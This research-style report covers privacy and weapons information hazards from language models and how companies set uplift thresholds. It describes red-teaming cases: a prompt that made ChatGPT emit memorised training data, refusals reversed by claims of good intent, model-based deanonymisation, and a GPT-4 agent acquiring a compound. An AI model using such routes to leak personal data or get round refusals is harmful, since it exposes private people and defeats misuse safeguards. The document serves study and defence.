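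In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) on Scatter Lab for eight violations of the country's privacy law. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes this as the commission's first sanction of an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information. The penalties came to about 15 cents for each person whose messages the company had used. Users also sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court ruled in June 2025, but the case is under appeal.

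### What deployed models still hold

Researchers can measure memorisation in two ways, which for a time gave very different results. A researcher who has the training data can give a model the start of a passage and check whether it produces the rest. By this measure, many models had memorised roughly 1% of their training data. An outsider has to find memorised text without access to the training data, and the attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of that model's data.

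Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that most of this gap came from the difficulty of checking whether output was memorised. They repeated the old attack on nine models with public training data and searched that data by computer for every long string in the output. Each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct memorised strings. People had checked the results of earlier attacks by hand, so those attacks had probably worked much better than anyone knew.

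ChatGPT at first looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model. Nasr and colleagues then found a kind of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, and they estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. They gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the problem before they published. The prompt did not work on the other commercial models they tried. Even so, the result weakens any assurance based on how a chatbot normally behaves, because training ChatGPT to answer as a helpful assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

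In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. They gave each model the text that came before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest completed almost a fifth of the email addresses but only about 3% of the ordinary telephone numbers.

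A stranger would usually do worse without the preceding text, and anyone who has that text may well have the whole document. Pythia is also much smaller than the leading commercial models, and few developers publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the count on most modern models. Still, there is little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work that reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models with public weights.

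### Inferring traits from ordinary writing

To measure how well language models infer personal traits from text, Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. To protect the commenters' privacy, they labelled the profiles themselves instead of hiring outsiders. The labels covered eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then tested nine models on the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of.

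GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It did especially well on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), followed by location (86.2%), and worst on income (62.5%), for which there were only 40 labels. Staab and colleagues estimated that the model did the work 240 times as fast as human readers and at a hundredth of the cost. After a commercial tool had deleted the places, names, dates and numbers it detected, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, because local slang and other indirect hints remained.

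These scores measure agreement with human readers. Nobody asked the Reddit users where they lived, and the test excluded traits that no reader could guess. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used better evidence, the age, gender and country that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan reported for themselves. These people also shared their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, an open model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

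The model's errors followed stereotypes. It associated technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans, so it misidentified half the women as men and got the country wrong for about half the Pakistani users. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Inference therefore exposes personal data about people who fit a model's assumptions and produces false descriptions of many others.

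A list of someone's traits is more dangerous when it can be used to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. A model that could search the web correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide their identity, since people who link to LinkedIn are not.

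In October 2026, Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person's public information. The best systems named 47% to 48% of the people. With web search switched off, three open models still named between 15% and 28%. Those results depend on both inference and memory, because the model has to interpret the hints in the interview and match them to someone in its training data. In one test, telling the models to protect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

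### Assistants that write on a user's behalf

An assistant that books hotels and answers messages needs a lot of information about its user. It may draw on past conversations, documents and connected apps, and details from these sources can end up in a message to somebody else. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a work trip for a user with diabetes. The assistant asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, and the coordinator can easily guess that the user has diabetes even though the assistant never mentions it.

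Huang and colleagues created ten fictional users, ten sensitive traits and ten routine tasks, and had a separate model guess the trait from each of the assistant's replies. They measured leaks only on tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive information. They also subtracted the rate at which the separate model guessed the trait correctly when the assistant had no record of it, so that lucky guesses would not count as leaks.

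When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash stated the trait outright in less than 1% of cases, but the reader could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively. The reader had three guesses, and a case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the trait away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol stated the trait in 10.3% of cases and the reader could infer it in 40.8%, while its task success rate was almost the same.

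In this experiment, the user wanted a hotel room, the coordinator asked an ordinary question, and nobody was trying to learn a secret. Cleaning the training data would not have helped, because the sensitive facts came from the user's own records.

### Regulators and the courts

In March 2023, ordinary software faults exposed ChatGPT users' data without the model reciting or inferring any of it. On 20 March, some users could see the titles of other people's conversations, after which the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, opened the best-known European case against a model developer. A fault that month also exposed subscribers' payment information, and South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won over the data of 687 Korean users, according to The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2024).

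The Garante's case soon covered more than the fault. The regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data, then conditionally suspended the ban in April 2023. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It had concluded that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for training on personal data. It also objected to the company's privacy notices, its lack of age checks and its failure to report the March incident.

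A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company with its main establishment in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator. OpenAI had no European establishment when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. But Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, and the court held that the case should then have gone to Ireland. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The annulled decision had been the only final enforcement decision on generative AI by any European authority under the GDPR, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

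In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would make it easier for developers to justify training on personal data as a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require each person's consent. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent.

The Korean and Italian decisions dealt mainly with how a company obtained and used data, and much less with what a model may infer from it. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that privacy law neglects inferred data. A company could therefore obtain every post lawfully and still use a model to infer things the writers never agreed to share.

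### Does prior publication excuse the model?

The person harmed by a leak often has no part in the conversation, and the user may have meant no harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) examined 499 reported incidents of all kinds and found that most harmed people other than the system's user, although public reports are not a representative sample. With leaked personal data, the victim is also a particular person, who is harmed by the disclosure itself. Someone whose medical condition reaches an employer has already lost some privacy, whatever the employer does next. Assessing weapons information, by contrast, requires estimating the chance that a future attacker will use it.

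Privacy law treats that loss as a matter of rights. The Korean regulator penalised Scatter Lab for using people's messages without consent, whether or not anyone later misused them. The biosecurity approach instead weighs the danger of a finding against its benefits. Privacy law's "legitimate interest" test also weighs a company's purposes against people's interests, but a chatbot's usefulness to millions of people does not by itself give its developer the right to use one person's data.

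Carlini and colleagues argue that a language model can violate privacy even when it repeats public information. They could find GPT-2's memorised text with a search engine, so the model added very little by the test of harm beyond what is already widely available. But they also apply contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate only if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. The person whose details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them as contact information for a software project. A chatbot that gives the same telephone number to a stranger asking about something else violates the expectation under which the person shared it.

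Taken alone, this argument may be too broad, because it would also apply to search engines, which show personal details outside their original setting. Prior publication is a reasonable partial defence when a model repeats a number that anyone would find in the first search result. The defence is weaker when the person has since taken the page down and the model still holds a copy. It does not apply to Scatter Lab, whose users wrote their messages in private.

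The defence is weakest for inference, because people may publish the clues without publishing the conclusion. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how part of a map in a delivery screenshot, a nearby restaurant and a regular commuter station can together narrow down where someone lives. Putting such clues together used to take time and skill. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a system that searched the web compiled a profile of one person for less than $3. For personal data, the baseline should therefore include how hard the facts are to find and combine, as well as whether they are public. Lermen and colleagues make a similar point about anonymous accounts. A skilled investigator could have recognised the clues their system used, but might have needed hours for each person.

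## Weapons information becomes a separate category, 2022 to 2024

People who want to build a weapon have to find and combine scattered facts. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of language model harms left out chemical and biological weapons. By 2024, OpenAI listed weapons information as an information hazard and treated personal data separately.

One early warning came from software for finding new medicines, not from a chatbot. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described using their AI software to look for toxic molecules instead, to find out how easily someone could misuse it. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. They did not make any of them, so the result was a list of predictions, and only someone with chemical training could have done much with it.

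*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, which are similar software built for biology. A design tool can propose something that nobody has published. The main worry about language models was that they could explain published knowledge to people who would not otherwise have found or understood it.

### Testing GPT-4 for weapons information

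That worry became prominent in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the risks of the company's new model. In August 2022, OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts for red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system so that the developer can correct it. More than 50 experts took part, including specialists in chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. They had access to early versions of GPT-4, including one with few safety measures.

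OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could give the necessary information to "proliferators", meaning people or states that try to acquire or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. It described information as one "ingredient" among several. A proliferator also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get because of export controls and licensing rules. OpenAI therefore concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to acquire or spread such weapons, but that it could change what information a proliferator had.

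To measure that change, the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. The testers finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases saving several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts could understand. It expected this to be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training.

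OpenAI left out much of what a reader would need to judge this early attempt to compare a model with a baseline. It did not report how many questions the testers asked, how much time they saved on average, or how often GPT-4 saved no time. The testers were also experts, who may notice a wrong answer and move on, whereas a beginner may spend weeks acting on it. But a beginner who does not know what to search for may gain more from a chatbot than an expert would.

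The value of a few saved hours is also hard to judge. They would make little difference to a group that is ready to spend two years on a weapon. They could matter more if the group has hundreds of such questions, or if a lone attacker would otherwise have given up. OpenAI did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for this purpose.

GPT-4 could also do things that a search engine could not. The testers noted that it could criticise a user's plan for acquiring a weapon and suggest improvements. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* adds that a language model can mention factors the user did not know to ask about. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. One suggested reason the cult failed is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces,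 a mistake a chatbot might have corrected. But the paper calls it an open question whether the models of the time taught such subjects any better than search engines.

The tests also showed serious weaknesses in GPT-4. Many of its answers were too vague to use or proposed impractical solutions, and some contained errors that could have delayed an attacker. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, and instructions with several steps were especially likely to be vague or inaccurate. The model repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, although it readily altered some compounds that were already public.

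Bostrom counts only true information as an information hazard, so the false answers here did not qualify, and they gave some protection. They often sounded persuasive, so an attacker who could not tell them from the true ones would have had to check everything, losing some of the time saved. This protection weakens as models become more accurate, and the same improvement makes them more useful to both students and would-be attackers. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false statements about the world.

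One tester examined another of the "ingredients" by connecting GPT-4 to chemistry databases and a purchasing catalogue. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were for sale. When the tester ordered one, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had trusted the tester's university connection or had made a mistake. One order is too little evidence to judge suppliers in general, but it suggests that controls on materials are not always as strict as they look.

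In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the test results "rarely alarming in themselves". It was more concerned that testers could trick GPT-4 into doing things its designers had tried to prevent.

OpenAI's main remedy was to train the released model to refuse. It reported that GPT-4 answered requests for all kinds of forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor. It also monitored use and could suspend or ban people who kept breaking its rules. However, refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, and OpenAI warned that the model still had latent harmful abilities.

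Privacy and cybersecurity each had their own heading in the GPT-4 system card. The privacy concern was that someone could combine the model with outside data to identify private individuals. Some remedies, including refusals and monitoring, were the same as for weapons, but OpenAI also removed personal information from the training data where it could. It did not report removing weapons information, and the only material besides personal data that it described filtering out was erotic text.

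### An hour with chatbots at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four dangerous viruses, outlined how scientists obtain such viruses and suggested ways to get round a lack of laboratory skill.

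The chatbots pointed all three groups to the modified H5N1 influenza viruses that Fouchier and Kawaoka had described in 2012, in papers that came out after the US biosecurity board's long argument over whether to publish them. This looks like a new form of attention hazard, because a chatbot in 2023 could bring up the papers in reply to a general question about pandemics, whereas a malicious reader in 2012 first had to hear about them. But a search engine might also have led the groups to the papers, which months of headlines had made unusually easy to find.

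The exercise could not settle this because it had no comparison group working without chatbots, and participants could also use search engines. It therefore showed what people with chatbots could find in an hour, but not how much of it they would have missed without them. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, which gave them an advantage over most beginners. Soice and colleagues acknowledged these limits, describing the exercise as qualitative and saying it lacked repeated prompts and detailed records.

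Soice and colleagues drew conclusions that went further than this evidence. They wrote in the abstract that their results suggest language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". But they also conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the process, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. They blamed this mostly on gaps in public knowledge about which viruses could cause one, rather than on the chatbots. That explanation leaves out tacit knowledge, which the exercise did not test because nobody did any laboratory work.

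The team also had to decide whether its own paper was an information hazard. It judged the risk of publishing tolerable because of its most reassuring finding, that the four viruses were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one on purpose.

Refusals did little to slow the groups down. The chatbots answered most questions freely, and a polite claim of good intentions was often enough to reverse a refusal. One group, which always said it was worried about laboratory accidents, met no refusals. DeepMind had described this problem of unknown intent, and a model can't solve it by accepting whatever users say about themselves.

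Soice and colleagues therefore proposed remedies that do not depend on the model's judgement of the user. Outside specialists would test every new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. Companies that make DNA to order would check every order for dangerous sequences. Developers would also leave the most dangerous papers out of their training data. By a preliminary estimate, removing less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. It would also make the models less useful to virologists.

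### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the concern with the US Senate on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He classed privacy as a short-term risk, along with bias, copyright and misinformation, and the misuse of biology as a medium-term risk, two to three years away. The long-term risks came from systems that might escape human control. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term.

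Amodei told the senators that some steps in causing biological harm required knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether a model could supply it. He said the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating the trend, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers put safeguards in place. Many more people would then be technically capable of a large-scale biological attack.

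This baseline was stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI had focused on public information that takes hours to find, and measured the time saved. Anthropic was looking for help that searching would not provide, which is closer to Lewis and colleagues' test of harm beyond what is already widely available. A model that only found public information faster could score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's.

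The forecast rested on growth in computing. Amodei suggested measuring the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

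Even the low end of that range is a large increase, but more computing power does not necessarily give a model a particular skill. A larger model may well learn missing facts that are buried in obscure papers, but more computing power may help much less if the missing pieces are tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. Amodei did not tell the public which kind the study had examined. He described the findings only in general terms and offered senators private briefings. That was a reasonable way to handle an information hazard, but it left outsiders unable to check the claim.

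Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rules Congress might write. Amodei recommended strict security for AI models and compulsory tests before release, which established companies can usually afford more easily than new ones. But he told the senators that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, two months before that period began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make CBRN weapons. This supports the direction and rough timing of Amodei's forecast, but it is weaker evidence than showing that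 a model can fill in every missing piece.

The wording also makes the forecast hard to refute. Amodei predicted only a risk, and only if safeguards were missing, and Anthropic and other companies were adding safeguards. The absence of an attack would therefore not prove him wrong. Controlled trials that compare beginners who use a model with beginners who do not are a more direct test.

### Where the classifications put weapons

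Researchers who classify AI risks had to find a place for this concern, and at first some kept DeepMind's older scheme. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 939 questions that a responsible model should not answer directly. It used five of the six risk areas from DeepMind's 2021 scheme. Of its 248 questions about information hazards, 112 were about private facts of individuals and 136 were about the secrets of organisations or governments. It listed terrorism under malicious uses, as a type of illegal activity. None of its 61 specific risks was about CBRN weapons.

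The models' answers suggest why the two areas need different remedies. GPT-4 refused outright on 204 of the 243 questions about malicious uses, but on only 51 of the questions about information hazards. On another 191 of the information hazard questions, it replied that it lacked the information, or gave an uncertain or general answer. Wang and colleagues counted these replies as safe, along with the refusals. But a chatbot's statement that it doesn't have someone's address is reassuring only if it is true, and Nasr and colleagues showed that ChatGPT's normal behaviour could conceal memorised text. Refusing a weapons question works even if the model could answer it, as long as the user cannot get round the refusal.

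In October 2023, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) replaced DeepMind's earlier category of "information hazards" with "Information & Safety Harms", which covers "sensitive, private, or hazardous information". An appendix divides the new category in two. "Privacy infringement" means leaking, generating or correctly inferring personal information, and the example is a real case in which a system leaked someone's credit card details. "Dissemination of dangerous information" means doing the same with information that could threaten security. The example is an explanation of how to create a new biohazard, which Weidinger and colleagues label hypothetical and support with a reference to OpenAI's work.

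DeepMind added biological danger to its scheme about 16 months after the 2022 version, which did not mention it. But weapons now appeared in two places, because the malicious-use area also included help with "weapon development". The new scheme separated privacy from weapons more clearly than the old one, but it left unclear whether the danger lies in the information or in the user.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from a project based at MIT, went further. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. To sort them, the researchers started with DeepMind's taxonomy and revised it until the risks fit, ending with seven domains. They put leaked and inferred personal information in "Privacy & security" and weapons in "Malicious actors & misuse", in a category shared with cyberattacks. No domain or subdivision is named "information hazards".

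Weapons also appear in a third domain, on the failures and limits of AI systems, under a category for dangerous capabilities. This category covers them because a model that can help develop weapons is dangerous whether a terrorist directs it or it pursues a harmful goal of its own. The duplication is deliberate, since Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to more than one domain.

They also describe a problem they call "jingle jangle fallacies", after a term from psychology, in which people use one name for different risks or different names for the same risk. "Information hazard" had become a good example of the first mistake. In *Do-Not-Answer* it meant personal data and institutional secrets. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, described filtering training data for harmful content and information hazards, and its examples included CBRN material. The card listed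 the removal of personal information separately.

OpenAI had described refusals and monitoring as GPT-4's defences against weapons requests. The GPT-4o wording shows that by 2024 it was also trying to keep some of the material out of the model, as Soice and colleagues had proposed and as developers were already doing with personal data.

### One concept or two

These changes could reflect a single concept that began with privacy and grew to include weapons. DeepMind's classifications partly support this account. The 2021 version already covered "safety-critical information", a category where weapons naturally fit. The 2023 version uses the same verbs for dangerous information as for private information: a model may leak, generate or correctly infer either.

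But the concern about weapons seems to have come from outside the research on information hazards. Neither the weapons section of the GPT-4 card, nor the MIT paper, nor Amodei's testimony uses the term "information hazard". OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO and its definition of dual-use technology from the US Department of Commerce. It cited DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy when explaining how it chose areas to test, but that taxonomy did not include biological weapons. The MIT team included people from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts.

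OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts, who included specialists in biological and nuclear danger, had probably influenced which risks it examined. It wrote that its way of finding experts was likely to favour risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

Most likely, then, biosecurity specialists brought the concern to AI companies in 2022 and 2023, and researchers fitted it into an existing category. Both groups had a connection to Bostrom. Lewis and colleagues applied his term "information hazard" to pathogens in 2018, and DeepMind applied it mostly to privacy in 2021. OpenAI's 2024 usage is closer to that of Lewis and colleagues.

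### Did weapons crowd out everyday harms?

Some critics thought the new attention to catastrophe came at the expense of people AI was already harming. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial was mainly about claims that AI might destroy humanity, and it argued that such talk served technology companies' interests and hindered the regulation of present harms. The same argument applies to weapons, because chatbots had already leaked real people's details by 2023, whereas the evidence about weapons consisted of tests and forecasts.

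Amodei's testimony shows what the critics had in mind. He called the short-term risks "certainly important". But his proposal for compulsory testing gave "top priority" to national security risks such as biological misuse, while the tests "could also cover" privacy and bias. His reasons were how soon the national security risks might arrive and how severe they would be.

Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that the two sides of the general dispute, researchers on ethics and researchers on extreme risks, were closer than they seemed. The two groups had long worked separately, partly because one studied present harms and the other future ones. As AI systems improved, both sets of risks increasingly came from the same technology and over similar periods. Both groups could therefore use the same evaluation methods, which should consider who uses a system and how it affects society as well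 as what the model can do.

There is also some evidence against crowding out. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reported survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Weapons did not dominate published tests either. In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues surveyed these tests and found 83 evaluations of stereotyping and other harms of representation. Information and safety harms, which include both privacy and dangerous information, were among the areas with the biggest gaps.

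The lists of risks that Slattery and colleagues collected also give similar coverage to privacy and to weapons and cyberattacks. Privacy leaks and inferences make up 5% of the risks, and weapons and cyberattacks together make up another 5%. Privacy appears in 56% of the documents, and weapons or cyberattacks in 60%. About 28 documents cover both topics, but roughly 15 cover weapons or cyberattacks without privacy, and about a dozen cover privacy without weapons or cyberattacks.

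None of this evidence measures money, staff or senior managers' attention, where crowding out would do the most damage. A survey of the public, for example, cannot show whether a company moved its engineers from privacy to biosecurity. The critics may therefore be right about some companies even if they are wrong about public debate.

The disagreement also depends on how to compare a common harm with a rare disaster. If there is a one in a thousand chance each year that a chatbot enables an attack that kills a million people, the average is 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify a great deal of attention. If the chance is one in a million, the average is one death a year. The tests of 2022 and 2023 could not distinguish between these two probabilities. Privacy harms are usually much smaller, but they are known to happen.

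## Uplift thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies can test how much help a model gives someone planning a mass killing, but they cannot calculate the chance that it will help someone carry one out. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, which set rules for testing their own models for severe risks and acting on the results. The central rule is usually a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, counts nine companies with such thresholds. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

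### From a threat to a decision

The company first describes a threat. In a common scenario, someone with a science degree but no experience with pathogens wants to kill many people and uses a chatbot as a tutor. The company then decides how much help to such a person would be unacceptable, and writes that down as the threshold.

The company then has to find out whether a model gives that much help. Nobody can test this directly, since a true test would have novices build a weapon. Companies instead use written questions about laboratory work, red teaming by specialists, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. Testers can also miss abilities that the public later discovers. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team can draw out everything that internet users eventually will, so a company should set its thresholds with a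 safety margin.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in computing power between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. The October 2024 version instead required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

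Companies then use the test results to decide whether to release a model. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the company could release a model that was far enough below the thresholds. It could also release one that had crossed a threshold if it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

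Safeguards against weapons requests usually come in layers. Anthropic's 2024 plan began with access controls, so that a vetted vaccine laboratory could get answers that a stranger could not. Classifiers, smaller programs that look for dangerous content, would check each question and each answer as the model wrote it. Slower, more thorough programs would review conversations afterwards, and staff would look for new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The company also has to protect the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without these filters.

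Most companies describe their thresholds in words and then judge whether the evidence meets them. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical test scores. An outsider can check a score more easily than a judgement, but a model can pass or fail a written test for reasons that have little to do with whether it would help a terrorist.

### The first thresholds

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. The policy did not specify which users the model had to help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defined the threshold in terms of help to people with basic technical backgrounds who wanted to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. It also restated the company's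 original promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that would substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 had four levels for CBRN weapons. A model rated "low" provided information about as useful as what people could already find online, and one rated "medium" gave experts meaningfully better help. A "high" model enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or enabled someone with as little training as an introductory biology course to create a CBRN threat. A "critical" model enabled anyone to create a known threat, enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the work with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI would release a model only if it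 scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing a model only if it scored high or lower.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set separate thresholds for helping amateurs and experts. The first covered models that significantly enabled a non-expert to develop known biological threats, increasing their ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". The second covered models that helped people with doctorates develop new threats. Both companies had adopted the distinction Lewis and colleagues drew in 2018 between the many people who lack skill and the few who have it.

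### The later wording

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's April 2025 framework reduced the four levels to two. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has a single CBRN threshold.

| Threshold | Whose ability must rise | Above what baseline | Towards what harm |
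|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | None stated | Making or obtaining, and using, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | New chemical or biological weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
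| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working without people | None stated | Highly dangerous new threats, or the complete production of a biological threat |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | No fixed date | Severe harm from CBRN weapons |

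The key phrases in these thresholds are matters of degree and contain no numbers, so each company has to decide how much uplift is significant. Anthropic's lower threshold applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic training. OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", where "counterfactual" means help beyond what the person could have managed otherwise. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale".

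Google DeepMind's phrase at least covers both how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm a weapon could do. But expected harm also depends on how many people will attempt an attack, which testing a model cannot show.

Measuring against a fixed year addresses a problem already seen with GPT-2, when OpenAI compared each release with the one before. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise this to 4%, 6% and 8%. Each model adds only two points to the one before it, but the third is six points above the 2021 baseline. A company that uses this baseline therefore cannot reach a dangerous level in small steps without noticing.

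A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, is less useful for estimating what would happen if the company withheld the model, because an attacker in 2026 may be able to use a rival's chatbot instead. Anthropic therefore analyses the absolute risk from its models. If its case for going ahead depends partly on what other developers are doing, it also analyses the marginal risk, which is how much risk its own models add. A model could be very dangerous by the standards of 2021 and still add almost nothing to what an attacker can get elsewhere.

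Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons in the most detail. A model meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of such weapons. The company gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to turn a design into a working weapon. Lewis and colleagues similarly warn that information is especially hazardous when it replaces a resource the attacker lacks.

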